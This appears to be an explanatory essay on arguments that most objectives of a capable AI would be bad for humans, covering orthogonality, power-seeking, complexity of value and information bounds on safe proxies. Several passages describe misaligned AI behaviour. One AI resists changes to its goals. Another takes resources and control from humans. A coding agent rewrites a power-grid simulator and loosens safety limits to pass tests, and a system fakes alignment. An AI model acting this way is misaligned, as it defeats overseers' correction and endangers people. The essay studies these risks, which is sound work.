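# Why most AI objectives might be bad for humans: the arguments that do not rest on competition for resources

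## What does it mean to say that most AI objectives are bad for humans?

Researchers who think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic usually rely on the claim that most of the objectives a very capable AI system might have would be bad for humans if the system achieved them. The system need not be malicious or faulty. For example, a system whose only objective was to compute the digits of pi could still do great damage in pursuing it.

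The claim is one premise in a larger argument. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, sets out that argument ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad). It assumes that humanity will build AI at least as capable as any person at nearly every task, and that nobody takes special precautions. It then argues in three steps. First, some of these systems will probably be goal-directed, meaning that they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world likelier than others. Second, the outcomes they prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. Third, they will be competent enough to bring those outcomes about, or at least to take control of the future away from humans. The claim about most objectives is part of the second step.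 Without it, the other two steps leave open that powerful, goal-directed AI could be good for humans.

### Objectives and utility functions

An *objective* is what an AI system acts to bring about. It can differ from what the system's makers asked for and from the score they used to train it. If an objective can be written as a score for every possible outcome, that scoring rule is called a *utility function*. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a standard version, with a finite set of outcomes and a function *u* that gives each a number between 0 and 1. Each course of action leads to a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. To get a lottery's expected utility, multiply each outcome's probability by its utility and add the results. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the available lottery with the highest total. Suppose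 *u* gives 1 to a world full of paperclips, 0.4 to the world as it is and 0 to a world with no paperclips. The agent would then give up the world as it is for any gamble between the other two that has a better than 40% chance of producing the world full of paperclips.

Machine learning has many concepts related to this idea. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists value functions, loss functions, reward functions and preference orderings among them. But the idea is so broad that it can become empty. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* points out that seemingly anything can be described as a utility maximiser (a rock maximises a function that rewards lying still), whereas only some intelligent systems are goal-directed. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, adds that exact maximisation is computationally intractable,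 so every physical system falls short of it. She imagines a spectrum from a thermostat to a system that buys research, influences culture and builds a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. The claim that most objectives are bad is about systems well towards the latter end.

### Why intelligence does not settle the matter

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) formulates the *orthogonality thesis* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. If the thesis is right, even a highly intelligent system would not necessarily see that paperclips are pointless and take up something better. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might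 not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates the argument by supposing that aliens offer a person a fortune for every paperclip. That person could work out how to make a great many, and would still eat and do useful research along the way. So a mind can answer the question "which plan yields the most paperclips?" A system that makes paperclips for their own sake has only that question to answer, and its goal need not make it any less intelligent. It would also have a reason to refuse any change to its goals, since a future self with kinder goals would make fewer paperclips.

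Moral philosophers may object that a fully rational agent would grasp moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom can grant this, because a system's power comes from its ability to plan, which doesn't require full rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly.

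All of this shows that bad objectives are possible, not that they are typical. Proving that an urn contains a black ball leaves open whether one ball in a million is black or all of them are. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis asserts only that at least one suitable design exists in the whole space of possible designs, and that the space also contains nice AIs. Bostrom notes that a given combination can be logically possible without being easy to build.

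Readers often take the orthogonality thesis to claim more than this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that unfriendly AI is possible from the claims that it is reasonably likely and that it is nearly certain, and argues that the arguments for possibility have almost no bearing on likelihood. It also includes two small polls of effective altruists, whose movement gives AI risk high priority. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a reworded version, 10 of 13 chose options describing mere possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly affected the answers, but readers do interpret the thesis in different ways.

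*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation of intelligence from goals. It argues that evolved intelligence is loaded with values from the start, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, and that paperclip scenarios are therefore highly unrealistic. If that is right, real minds will not be spread evenly across all pairings of intelligence and goal. The claim that a highly intelligent system could pursue a goal like making paperclips would still hold, because one possible design is enough to make it true. The objection is also not wholly reassuring, because values rooted in a system's own survival need not include concern for anyone else's survival.

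### The resource-competition argument

The usual argument that most AI objectives, not just some possible ones, are bad for humans relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals are likely to share them. Bostrom names self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The resource-competition argument is based on the last of these, together with control.

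1. A very capable AI system has an objective and is good at finding actions that further it.
2. For most objectives, more matter, energy and control make success likelier or more complete.
3. So the system has reason to acquire them, and to go on doing so while the gain exceeds the cost.
4. Humans live on the same resources, and human bodies consist of them.
5. If the objective gives humans no weight and the system has no use for them, it takes what they need, and they die or lose control of their future.

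Tarsney supports the second step mathematically by asking what a *random agent* would do, meaning one whose utility function is drawn from a probability distribution with three properties. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change the function's probability, every region of possible functions with non-zero volume must have non-zero probability, and total indifference must have probability zero. He measures power by the set of lotteries that an agent can reach. If position A offers every lottery that B offers and some others, a random agent is more likely to choose A. If B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's, so that A extends them in every direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1, because whatever B's best lottery is, A lets the agent move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power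 come close to this second case, though Tarsney grants that this comparison is quite idealised.

Real options are rarely so easy to rank by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. Suppose also that an agent assigns a utility of 1 to outcomes it likes and 0 to the rest. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes should take the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that likes only one should take the second, which gives it 1/4 rather than 1/9. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict both choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can do so without further information about the agents' goals. His positive results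 apply most strongly where a system has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under nearly any objective.

Even where the second step holds, the argument needs three conditions, and critics have pressed on each.

The resource argument requires that more resources keep helping the AI achieve its objective. Grace notes that goals which are easily satisfied, or which concern only the near future, give little reason to take control of the universe. Someone who wants to win the timed chess game in front of her should not go off to amass capital first. Bostrom replies that even modest goals can give a system reason to acquire more resources. A system told to make exactly 32 paperclips could use them to check the count repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain each time. This reply applies only to a system that maximises expected utility, has nothing better to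 do, and loses nothing it values by making the extra checks. Grace also argues that control may be too hard to get to be worth pursuing. Controlling the universe would in theory help with her search for romance, but getting that control would take far too much to be worth considering. Whether it would be worthwhile for an AI depends on how easily the AI could overpower humanity, which is an empirical question.

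Resources must also be scarce, in the sense that the system's gain is somebody's loss. In Grace's example, an agent that wants everything red and another that wants everything cubic could settle on red cubes, but they would compete if each project might fail for lack of energy. Power alone does not create the conflict. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could dictate the toppings. Each has absolute power over the order without anyone losing anything.

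Finally, the AI must neither value nor need humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue power, and the much stronger claim that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A defender can answer that the fifth step already assumes the AI has no such scruples. But then the argument covers only objectives that give humans no weight, or too little, and the usefulness of resources cannot show that most objectives are like that.

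### Most of which objectives?

What "most" means here depends on which set of objectives we count and how we count them. Writers have at least three different sets in mind.

The widest set is *all possible objectives*, from which the objective of Tarsney's random agent is drawn. Because there are infinitely many utility functions, "most" has to be defined by a weighting, which is a probability distribution over objectives. A symmetric weighting favours no outcome over another, so each outcome is equally likely to be an agent's favourite (ignoring ties). Even then, the share of objectives that favour human thriving depends on how finely the outcomes are described. If the list has three outcomes and people thrive in one of them, a third of objectives favour that outcome. If each of the other two is split into a thousand different arrangements of matter, the share falls to one in 2,001.

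A narrower set contains only *objectives that someone could write down*. If utilities can be any real number, nearly all utility functions have no finite description, so this set is a vanishingly small and perhaps unrepresentative part of the whole space. In practice, most objectives people write down are short. AI Impacts describes an AI whose only goal is to increase one company's revenue, which could be valuable to that company for a time and dangerous later. Bostrom thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting grains of sand than one with human-like values.

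Present AI systems, however, get their objectives through training, so the relevant set is *the objectives that training would produce*. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* sets out several competing hypotheses about what those would be and tries to assign them probabilities. Thorstad argues that facts about the wider space of possible objectives are a poor guide to this narrower set. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of actions multiplies the criminal alternatives, but this doesn't make it likely that he would have become a criminal. Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, but he also offers no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything close to random.

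So one of the three readings can be true while another is false. It could be true that almost all possible objectives are terrible for humans but false that almost all trained ones are. An argument about all possible objectives is still useful as a warning about what happens if training fails to steer an AI's objectives, but how strong that warning is depends on how badly training fails.

### Bad in what sense?

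"Bad" can also mean different things. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* lists human extinction, disempowerment, vast numbers of deaths and a dystopian world as separate catastrophes. Three meanings matter most for the arguments about objectives: extinction, loss of control over the future, and loss of most of the value the future could have had.

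Human deaths, the loss of human control and the loss of the future's value do not always occur together. An AI that left Earth to its inhabitants and turned the rest of the reachable universe into paperclips would kill nobody, yet it might destroy nearly all the value the future could have had. An AI that governed wisely but against everyone's wishes would end human control while perhaps preserving most of what people care about. Thorstad points out that some philosophers would not count extinction as a loss, for instance because they expect wiser and more numerous successors.

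Grace's wording of the premise has changed. In 2022 she described the outcomes as "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights", which is a claim about value. The 2024 version at AI Impacts describes them as being as bad as human extinction. The resource-competition argument bears most directly on survival and control. Someone mainly concerned with the value of the long-run future needs to know what the AI would do with the resources it gained.

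### Why someone might want other support

The sharpest doubt about the resource argument accepts that a powerful AI would seek resources, but questions whether humans have anything worth taking. In the online debate *But why would the AI kill us?*, one contributor called the gain from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error. He estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. A very slight preference for people living or dying would then be enough to decide whether they survive. These figures are guesses, and the same contributor allowed that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weaker AI to win a conflict. But if they are even roughly right, the outcome depends on the details of the AI's objective rather than on a universal appetite for resources.

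Grace worries more generally that the basic case proves too much. Corporations are also goal-directed, seek power and have goals that plainly differ from humanity's, yet people do not usually regard them as an existential threat. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that existing work already answers her objections, or that the objections do not apply to a slightly different version of the argument.

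The support for the premise depends on which version one adopts. Grace's 2022 outline gave two reasons why goals that diverge from human ones would conflict with them intensely: most goals create incentives to control everything, and value is "fragile", so that an agent with merely similar values would make a future worth almost nothing. At the same step, the 2024 page at AI Impacts mentions only the incentives. Someone who doubts those incentives would find little in the 2024 version to connect a diverging goal with disaster, but the 2022 version would still offer the fragility of value as a reason. Other possible reasons are that human values may be so complex that few objectives match them, and that an AI might harm people without wanting anything they own, either because they threaten its plans or as a by-product of industry.

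## Why would the complexity of human values make a matching objective rare?

If human values take a lot of information to describe, an objective that matched them would need a long and specific description, and an AI system would be unlikely to end up with that objective by luck. This argument assumes nothing about what an AI would do with matter or energy, but it needs a way to measure how much information a description contains.

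### Kolmogorov complexity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a thing is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A sequence of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has low complexity, because a single line of code can print it. A sequence of the same length that records coin flips almost certainly has no pattern that a program could exploit, so the shortest program that prints it will be about as long as the sequence.

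Most sequences, like the coin flips, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), but fewer than 2⁷⁹²¹ programs of 990 bytes or less. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 10²³ has a program at least ten bytes shorter than itself.

The same measure applies to an objective, except that the program takes a description of an outcome and returns a score. A program that scored outcomes by how much diamond they contain would be fairly short, since diamond is just carbon atoms in a certain arrangement.

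### The complexity-of-value thesis

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a page in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, applies this idea to human values. One formulation of the thesis is that there is "no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". According to the thesis, if programmers had to finish an AI system without letting it learn anything further from people, its utility function would need to contain a large amount of data for the system to do the right things.

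The word "non-meta" leaves a large exception. According to a reply in the comments, a meta solution adds a level of indirection. For example, an AI might learn values from labelled examples and ask about unclear cases, or model people's minds to work out what they meant by an instruction. The thesis rules out writing down the one true goal in a few lines, but it allows that a fairly short recipe for *finding out* what people want might exist.

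Arbital also excludes short programs that nobody could acceptably run. A tiny program might pick out human values by re-running evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembled humanity. Human values would then be simple by the measure of Kolmogorov complexity, which counts a program's length but not its running time. The thesis is therefore about short descriptions that developers could use and know to be reliable.

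As evidence, Arbital cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues that we can't shorten this list by treating freedom, say, as a means to happiness, unless the optimiser is weak. A weak AI that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom because freedom makes them slightly happier. With enough power, it would find a more effective method, such as making many brains and setting them all to maximum happiness, and would no longer have any use for freedom. People who object to that outcome must have valued freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

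Individual items on the list are complicated too. Arbital gives the example of someone explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes a universe filled with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a convincing simulation. The person explains that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the previous answers.

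Factual knowledge seems to be different, because much of it can be learned by following a few principles, such as preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Arbital suggests that this is why a species that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later discover general relativity. If values have no comparable core of principles, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well could still fail on a fourth.

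Arbital concedes that it has no general proof that every attempt to simplify human values must fail. It relies partly on the counting argument: most long strings have no short description, so human values probably have none either. This is weak on its own, because the argument applies to strings chosen at random, and nobody thinks human values arose that way. A long table of planetary positions also looks complicated, yet a few laws of motion generate nearly all of it. The thesis needs some reason to think that human values are harder to describe briefly than such a table.

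### Many drives and no single aim

The usual argument starts from evolution. Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) describes the human brain as implementing "a thousand shards of desire". Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but instead of giving people that aim, it gave them many separate drives that tended to have that effect. A mother doesn't derive her love for her daughter from a deeper principle, and that love is a different drive from the daughter's love for her. If this is right, a short description of how human values arose doesn't tell us what those values are. An AI told to maximise human reproduction would have an objective that reflects the evolutionary process but leaves out most of what people value.

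*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* counts all systematic preferences as values, not just moral ones. It argues that they often conflict, depend on context and multiply the more one reflects on them. It also argues that people act on most of them without being aware of it, and concludes that nobody can explicitly program them into an AI. This is better evidence that values are hard to write down than that they have no short description. Native speakers follow grammar rules that they can't state, and some of those rules are short. If conflicts between values make a person's preferences inconsistent, no utility function matches them exactly, so a "matching objective" has to mean one that reconciles them in a reasonable way.

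### The case against one-line utility functions

Yudkowsky wrote his essay about people who thought they had found a very simple utility function that would make a superintelligent AI safe. One proposal was to have the AI maximise complexity. If asked about a mother's love for her children, a defender of this proposal might answer that the AI would encourage the relationship because it is complex.

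Yudkowsky objects that an AI really searching for the most complex thing it could make would not stop at parents and children, because something else would almost certainly be more complex. He also notes that the proponent defends complexity by pointing out that it would lead to parental love, which suggests that love is what he actually values. Someone who valued only complexity would approve of parental love only as long as it made the world more complex.

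These objections work well against people who recommend a principle for its attractive consequences, but less well against those who accept the principle wherever it leads, as some utilitarians do with happiness. One commenter on the essay reported trying to reduce their own morality to a few explicit values and, when the two conflicted, often deciding that the morality should change. People who reason this way may end up with simpler values than Yudkowsky expects, but an AI built on one person's simplified values would still fail to match everyone else's.

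### From complexity to rarity

Complexity makes an objective rare only under a weighting that favours short descriptions. If all objectives are weighted equally, a complicated objective is no rarer than any other single objective. The standard weighting that favours short descriptions gives an objective a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the length in bits of its shortest program. This is the probability of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit, since all *n* flips must come up the right way.

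The argument then runs as follows.

1. The shortest program for an objective that matches human values is long.
2. Many other objectives have much shorter programs.
3. The process that gives an AI system its objective weights objectives by something like 2⁻ⁿ.
4. So the system is far more likely to get one of the simpler objectives.

Suppose a matching objective takes 1,000 more bits to specify than a simpler one. That is only 125 bytes, about a sentence of plain text. The matching objective then has 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, of the simpler one's weight. This ratio depends only on the difference between their lengths.

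This figure holds only if every extra bit has to be right. If 900 of them recorded details that nobody minded changing, 2⁹⁰⁰ variants would be equally acceptable. Together they would have 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the rival's weight, or about 10⁻³⁰. That is still tiny, but it is about 10²⁷¹ times the original figure.

The third step is the most doubtful, because developers train AI systems rather than generating programs by coin flips. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, points out that any probability distribution over an infinite list of programs has to favour shorter ones in some sense, because the probabilities must add up to 1. This is a much weaker claim than that each extra bit halves a program's weight. Whether training favours simple objectives, and how strongly, is an empirical question.

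The complexity of human values shows only that most AI objectives would differ from ours, not that the differences would be harmful. Few AI systems would share one listener's exact taste in music, but a system with slightly different taste would still play tolerable songs. Arbital's case for danger therefore includes a separate claim, known as the fragility of value, that small errors in an objective would destroy most of what people care about.

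### The length depends on the language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. If a programming language had a built-in command that scored outcomes by human values, the matching objective would be a single word, while counting diamond might take several lines.

The usual answer is the *invariance theorem*. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) gives a standard version, in which changing the reference language shifts Kolmogorov complexity only by a constant that does not depend on the thing described. This constant becomes negligible for very long strings, but it may not be when comparing two particular objectives. Translating the imaginary command into Python would require writing out its whole definition, so the constant would be about as large as the complexity of human values. A gap of 1,000 bits between two objectives could vanish or reverse. Carlsmith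 likewise says that he doesn't know when these constants can safely be ignored.

Something a little like the imaginary language already exists. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) defines a version of Kolmogorov complexity that replaces the general-purpose computer with a language model. A program is then a string of bits that fixes the random choices the model makes as it generates text. Likely texts have short programs. A text that the model would produce one time in a thousand needs roughly ten bits. Since these models learn from human writing, familiar statements about kindness or fairness would probably have short programs.

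A defender of the complexity thesis can answer that the relevant language is the one in which a particular AI system stores its objective. When researchers expected programmers to write objectives by hand, that language was source code. In a system trained on human text, it is the vocabulary of concepts the system has learned.

### Pointing to values instead of spelling them out

If a system already has a concept of human values, its objective only has to refer to that concept, not repeat everything in it. Suppose the system has about a million concepts and numbers them all. Twenty binary digits are enough to pick out any one of them, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Specifying a matching objective then takes 20 bits in total, rather than 1,000 extra bits, however much information the concept contains.

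Carlsmith makes the same point with a larger number, noting that a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts could refer to each with a 50-bit label. He compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. A network may need more capacity to represent *wabi-sabi*, but once it has both concepts, it isn't obvious that pursuing one takes much more capacity than pursuing the other. Even if the model stored simpler concepts first, with pleasure 15th and *wabi-sabi* 125,355th, their labels would take 4 and 17 bits. He offers this as a toy picture and warns against relying on it, since nobody knows that models store their goals as labels of this kind.

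Experiments on language models show how much a trained system can shorten the description of a task. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. In the experiments, the program could use a trained model's weights, which did not count towards its length. Before adaptation, none of the three models tested solved more than 30% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's accuracy to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits greatly improved another model's translation from English to French.

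These figures are upper limits, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the figures don't measure the complexity of human values. The last improvements could also require a lot of information. One model reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, although further training by its developers greatly reduced the information needed. By analogy, specifying a rough version of human values in a trained model might take little information, and specifying an exact version might take much more.

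An engineer can supply 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, in an instant. But a process that chose the bits by coin flips would have a probability of about 10⁻¹³¹² of producing one particular program of that length. Learned concepts therefore weaken the argument from complexity most when someone deliberately chooses the objective.

Pointing to a concept the system already has also shortens the descriptions of other objectives. A system with a concept of human values also has concepts of paperclips, hydrogen and company revenue, and each of those can be specified in 20 bits too. The complexity of human values would no longer put the matching objective at a special disadvantage, but a concept picked at random would be human values only about one time in a million. A developer who could choose the concept would need only the equivalent of twenty yes-or-no answers to specify it, provided that the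 system had the right concept. The system might also have concepts of what people say they value, what they approve of and what they reward, and the developer could mistake any of these for the intended one.

### Barnett's argument from language models

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claims that language models have already solved much of the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett distinguishes this from the problem of making an AI care about maximising that function. In his reading, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), especially Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, had expected both problems to be difficult, and the first mainly because human values are complex.

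Barnett's evidence was GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant, even when their words allowed a silly interpretation. He predicted that developers would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and treat its answers as an adequate human value function. He thought the complexity of value showed little more than that an AI should learn human values instead of having programmers write them out.

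A commenter on the Arbital page had raised a similar doubt about how much the thesis matters. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, it would be rash to commit irrevocably to one written definition of that goal. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that simple tasks can also go wrong. For example, it may be hard to get an AI to paint every car pink without also filling the galaxies with pink cars.

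MIRI's researchers answered arguments like Barnett's by distinguishing between knowing what people value and pursuing it. Barnett quotes Soares's recollection that people had always expected a capable AI to learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing humans, and that "the hard bit is in making it care". He also quotes an example from MIRI's 2017 research agenda. People have learned that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but this has not made them adopt evolution's "aim" and disapprove of contraception.

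A short description of the right objective does not cause a system to adopt it. "Do whatever a wise judge would approve" is a short instruction, and a good language model might serve as the judge, but the system could still pursue something else. Complexity also makes adoption harder, because many details have to carry over from the system's knowledge to its objective, and an error could enter at any of them.

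Barnett agrees that understanding is not the same as caring, and he denies that MIRI thought a capable AI would fail to understand people. He argues that a model that gives its judgements openly on request is more useful than one with hidden knowledge. Some older writing supports him, including an Arbital page he quotes. According to the page, a function for working out human values from evidence might be much simpler than the values themselves, but as of 2017 every formal proposal for one had quickly failed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. The timing matters because developers can use a model's grasp of values to build later systems only if that grasp arrives before AI becomes too powerful to control.

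A year later, Barnett restated his argument in terms of behaviour. Around 2015, he wrote, many people concerned with AI safety expected a general AI to follow a specified goal rigidly and literally, even when the result was absurd. Language models usually carry out instructions as their users intended. This behaviour is stronger evidence than correct answers to ethical questions, because it concerns what the systems do. But it comes mostly from familiar situations, where pursuing human values and pursuing something close to them tend to produce the same behaviour.

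### The dispute since 2025

Some writers now treat the older problem as solved. *alignment is proven tractable* (2026) claims that computers could not grasp people's meanings and preferences ten years ago but now can, and calls this a paradigm shift. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* disagrees with researchers who think the field is most of the way to a solution, but accepts that the change was large. In 2019, prominent researchers were still debating whether AI would ever understand human values. AlphaGo Zero, a leading system of the time, had learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which taught it nothing about what people care about. Later systems got that information from training on human text, before developers tried to shape their behaviour.

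Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text helps, but not by much. In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier…*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they allow that human concepts may have "short words in an AI's mental dictionary". But they expect an AI's behaviour to come from a tangle of internal mechanisms, including drives that might be only loosely related to human concepts, and not from a list of such words from which it pursues the ones people would choose. They compare the improvement in the odds to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, instead of the complete works of Shakespeare. This makes success vastly more likely, but still astronomically unlikely. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the site, they argue that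 even a slight concern for people would help only if it were exactly the right kind.

The monkey comparison assumes that almost nothing steers the process towards human values, which supporters of present methods would dispute. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not provide evidence for the claim in its title. Evidence is hard to find partly because a system that cares about people and one that merely knows what they value could give identical answers to an ethical question. A system's behaviour is more informative when it conflicts with what the system evidently knows. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chatbots that seem to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. If a model can explain why this is harmful and does it anyway, it is not acting on what it knows. Such cases are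 evidence that present training does not reliably make systems pursue the human values they know about, but they don't show that a match is as unlikely as the monkey comparison suggests.

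## How much information would a safe objective need?

A rough approximation of human values would be a good enough objective for an AI system if pursuing it would still produce an acceptable future. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information such an approximation must contain. They conclude that the amount is prohibitive for a sufficiently capable system, but this conclusion depends heavily on how far a judgement about one outcome carries over to others.

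### The designer, the proxy and the environment

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's *true reward* gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events, which for an agent that maintains a company's software would include every future request, piece of data and test log. The agent never sees the true reward and instead receives a *proxy*, which the designer may have written by hand or trained on people's choices. The agent then learns how the environment works and picks the plan with the highest expected proxy score.

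The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning that it scores outcomes and ignores how they came about. Training an AI to imitate people's actions, by contrast, would score the actions themselves. The designer also has to choose the proxy before the agent learns about its environment and cannot revise it later.

Marklund and colleagues measure the proxy's quality by its *mutual information* with the true reward, which is the number of bits the proxy reveals about the true reward. This differs from Kolmogorov complexity, since a proxy made of a billion coin flips would be highly complex but have no mutual information with anyone's values. If the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length, the mutual information cannot exceed the number of bits in the message. For instance, a person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit.

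### Why a clumsy agent is safer than a skilled one

A humanoid robot run by a neural network with random settings will probably fall over and lie there. Its behaviour contains no information about the world or about what people want. The best expected true reward from any policy without such information is called the *contemporary value*, because it is roughly what the designer has before deploying any AI.

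Suppose a superintelligent robot understands the world perfectly, but its objective is a random network that turns camera images into scores. It would do everything it could to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting world might look nothing like ours. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward from skilfully optimising an objective that contains no information about human values.

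The fallen robot leaves the world mostly unchanged, with much that people value still in it. The skilled robot replaces that world with whichever attainable outcome its objective ranks highest. Because the objective is unrelated to human values, this amounts to drawing an outcome at random, and in the cases considered here nearly all outcomes are worth close to nothing. This can happen even if the objective doesn't require anything people own, as long as the robot has enough power to reach outcomes far from the present one.

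Marklund and colleagues place a safety threshold between the two values and call performance below it catastrophic. They assume and illustrate the gap between these values but do not prove it. If most attainable futures were about as good as the present, optimising a random objective would do little harm. They define catastrophe in terms of value, so it need not involve extinction, and an agent that maximised the exact opposite of human values could do much worse.

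They also give an example with a more realistic proxy. A utility company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its power grid, and rewards it for having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent that took random actions would struggle even to get a code change accepted. The company could patch this flaw once it knew about it, but there may be too many possible flaws to list beforehand.

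### The theorem

Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the mutual information *I* between the proxy and the true reward. If the agent's expected true reward reaches the safety threshold, then

*I* ≥ (1/*a*) × *D*(*v*, *b*)

Here *v* is the safety threshold. The baseline term *b* is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that results from optimising an uninformed objective. An outcome's *attainability* is the probability that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and *a* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

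*D*(*v*, *b*) = *v* log₂(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*))

The theorem has two main conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, and the true reward must be independent of what the agent can attain.

When *b* is tiny, *D* is roughly *v* × log₂(1/*b*), which grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. If one outcome in a million is safe, identifying one takes about 20 bits.

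The other factor, 1/*a*, is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify, since any one of them may turn out to be impossible. This is like asking a friend to order your dinner at a restaurant neither of you has seen. If each dish you name has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being on the menu, you need to name about a thousand dishes you would be happy to eat.

A simple case shows why the factors multiply. Suppose each outcome is safe with probability *b*, independently of the others, and the outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups. Only one group will turn out to be attainable, and the designer has to finish the proxy without knowing which. The agent will then choose the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. For this choice to be safe with probability *v*, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in a fraction *v* of the groups on average, whereas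 a random ranking would achieve only *b*. Raising the fraction from *b* to *v* takes at least *D* bits per group on average, and information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is at least a billion times *D* bits.

### A gigabyte or a billion terabytes?

With a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of one in a million and an attainability of one in a billion, *D* is 0.5 × log₂(500,000) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5), which is about 9.47 − 0.5, or 8.97 bits. Multiplying by a billion gives about 9 billion bits, or 1.1 gigabytes. That much data is easy to store, but getting it from human feedback at one bit per choice would require people to make at least 9 billion choices between pairs of options.

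The bound is much more sensitive to attainability than to the baseline. If the baseline term *b* were one in a trillion, the bound would only about double, to 2.4 gigabytes, because it depends on the logarithm of *b*. If attainability were one in a trillion, the bound would be a thousand times larger, at 1.1 terabytes.

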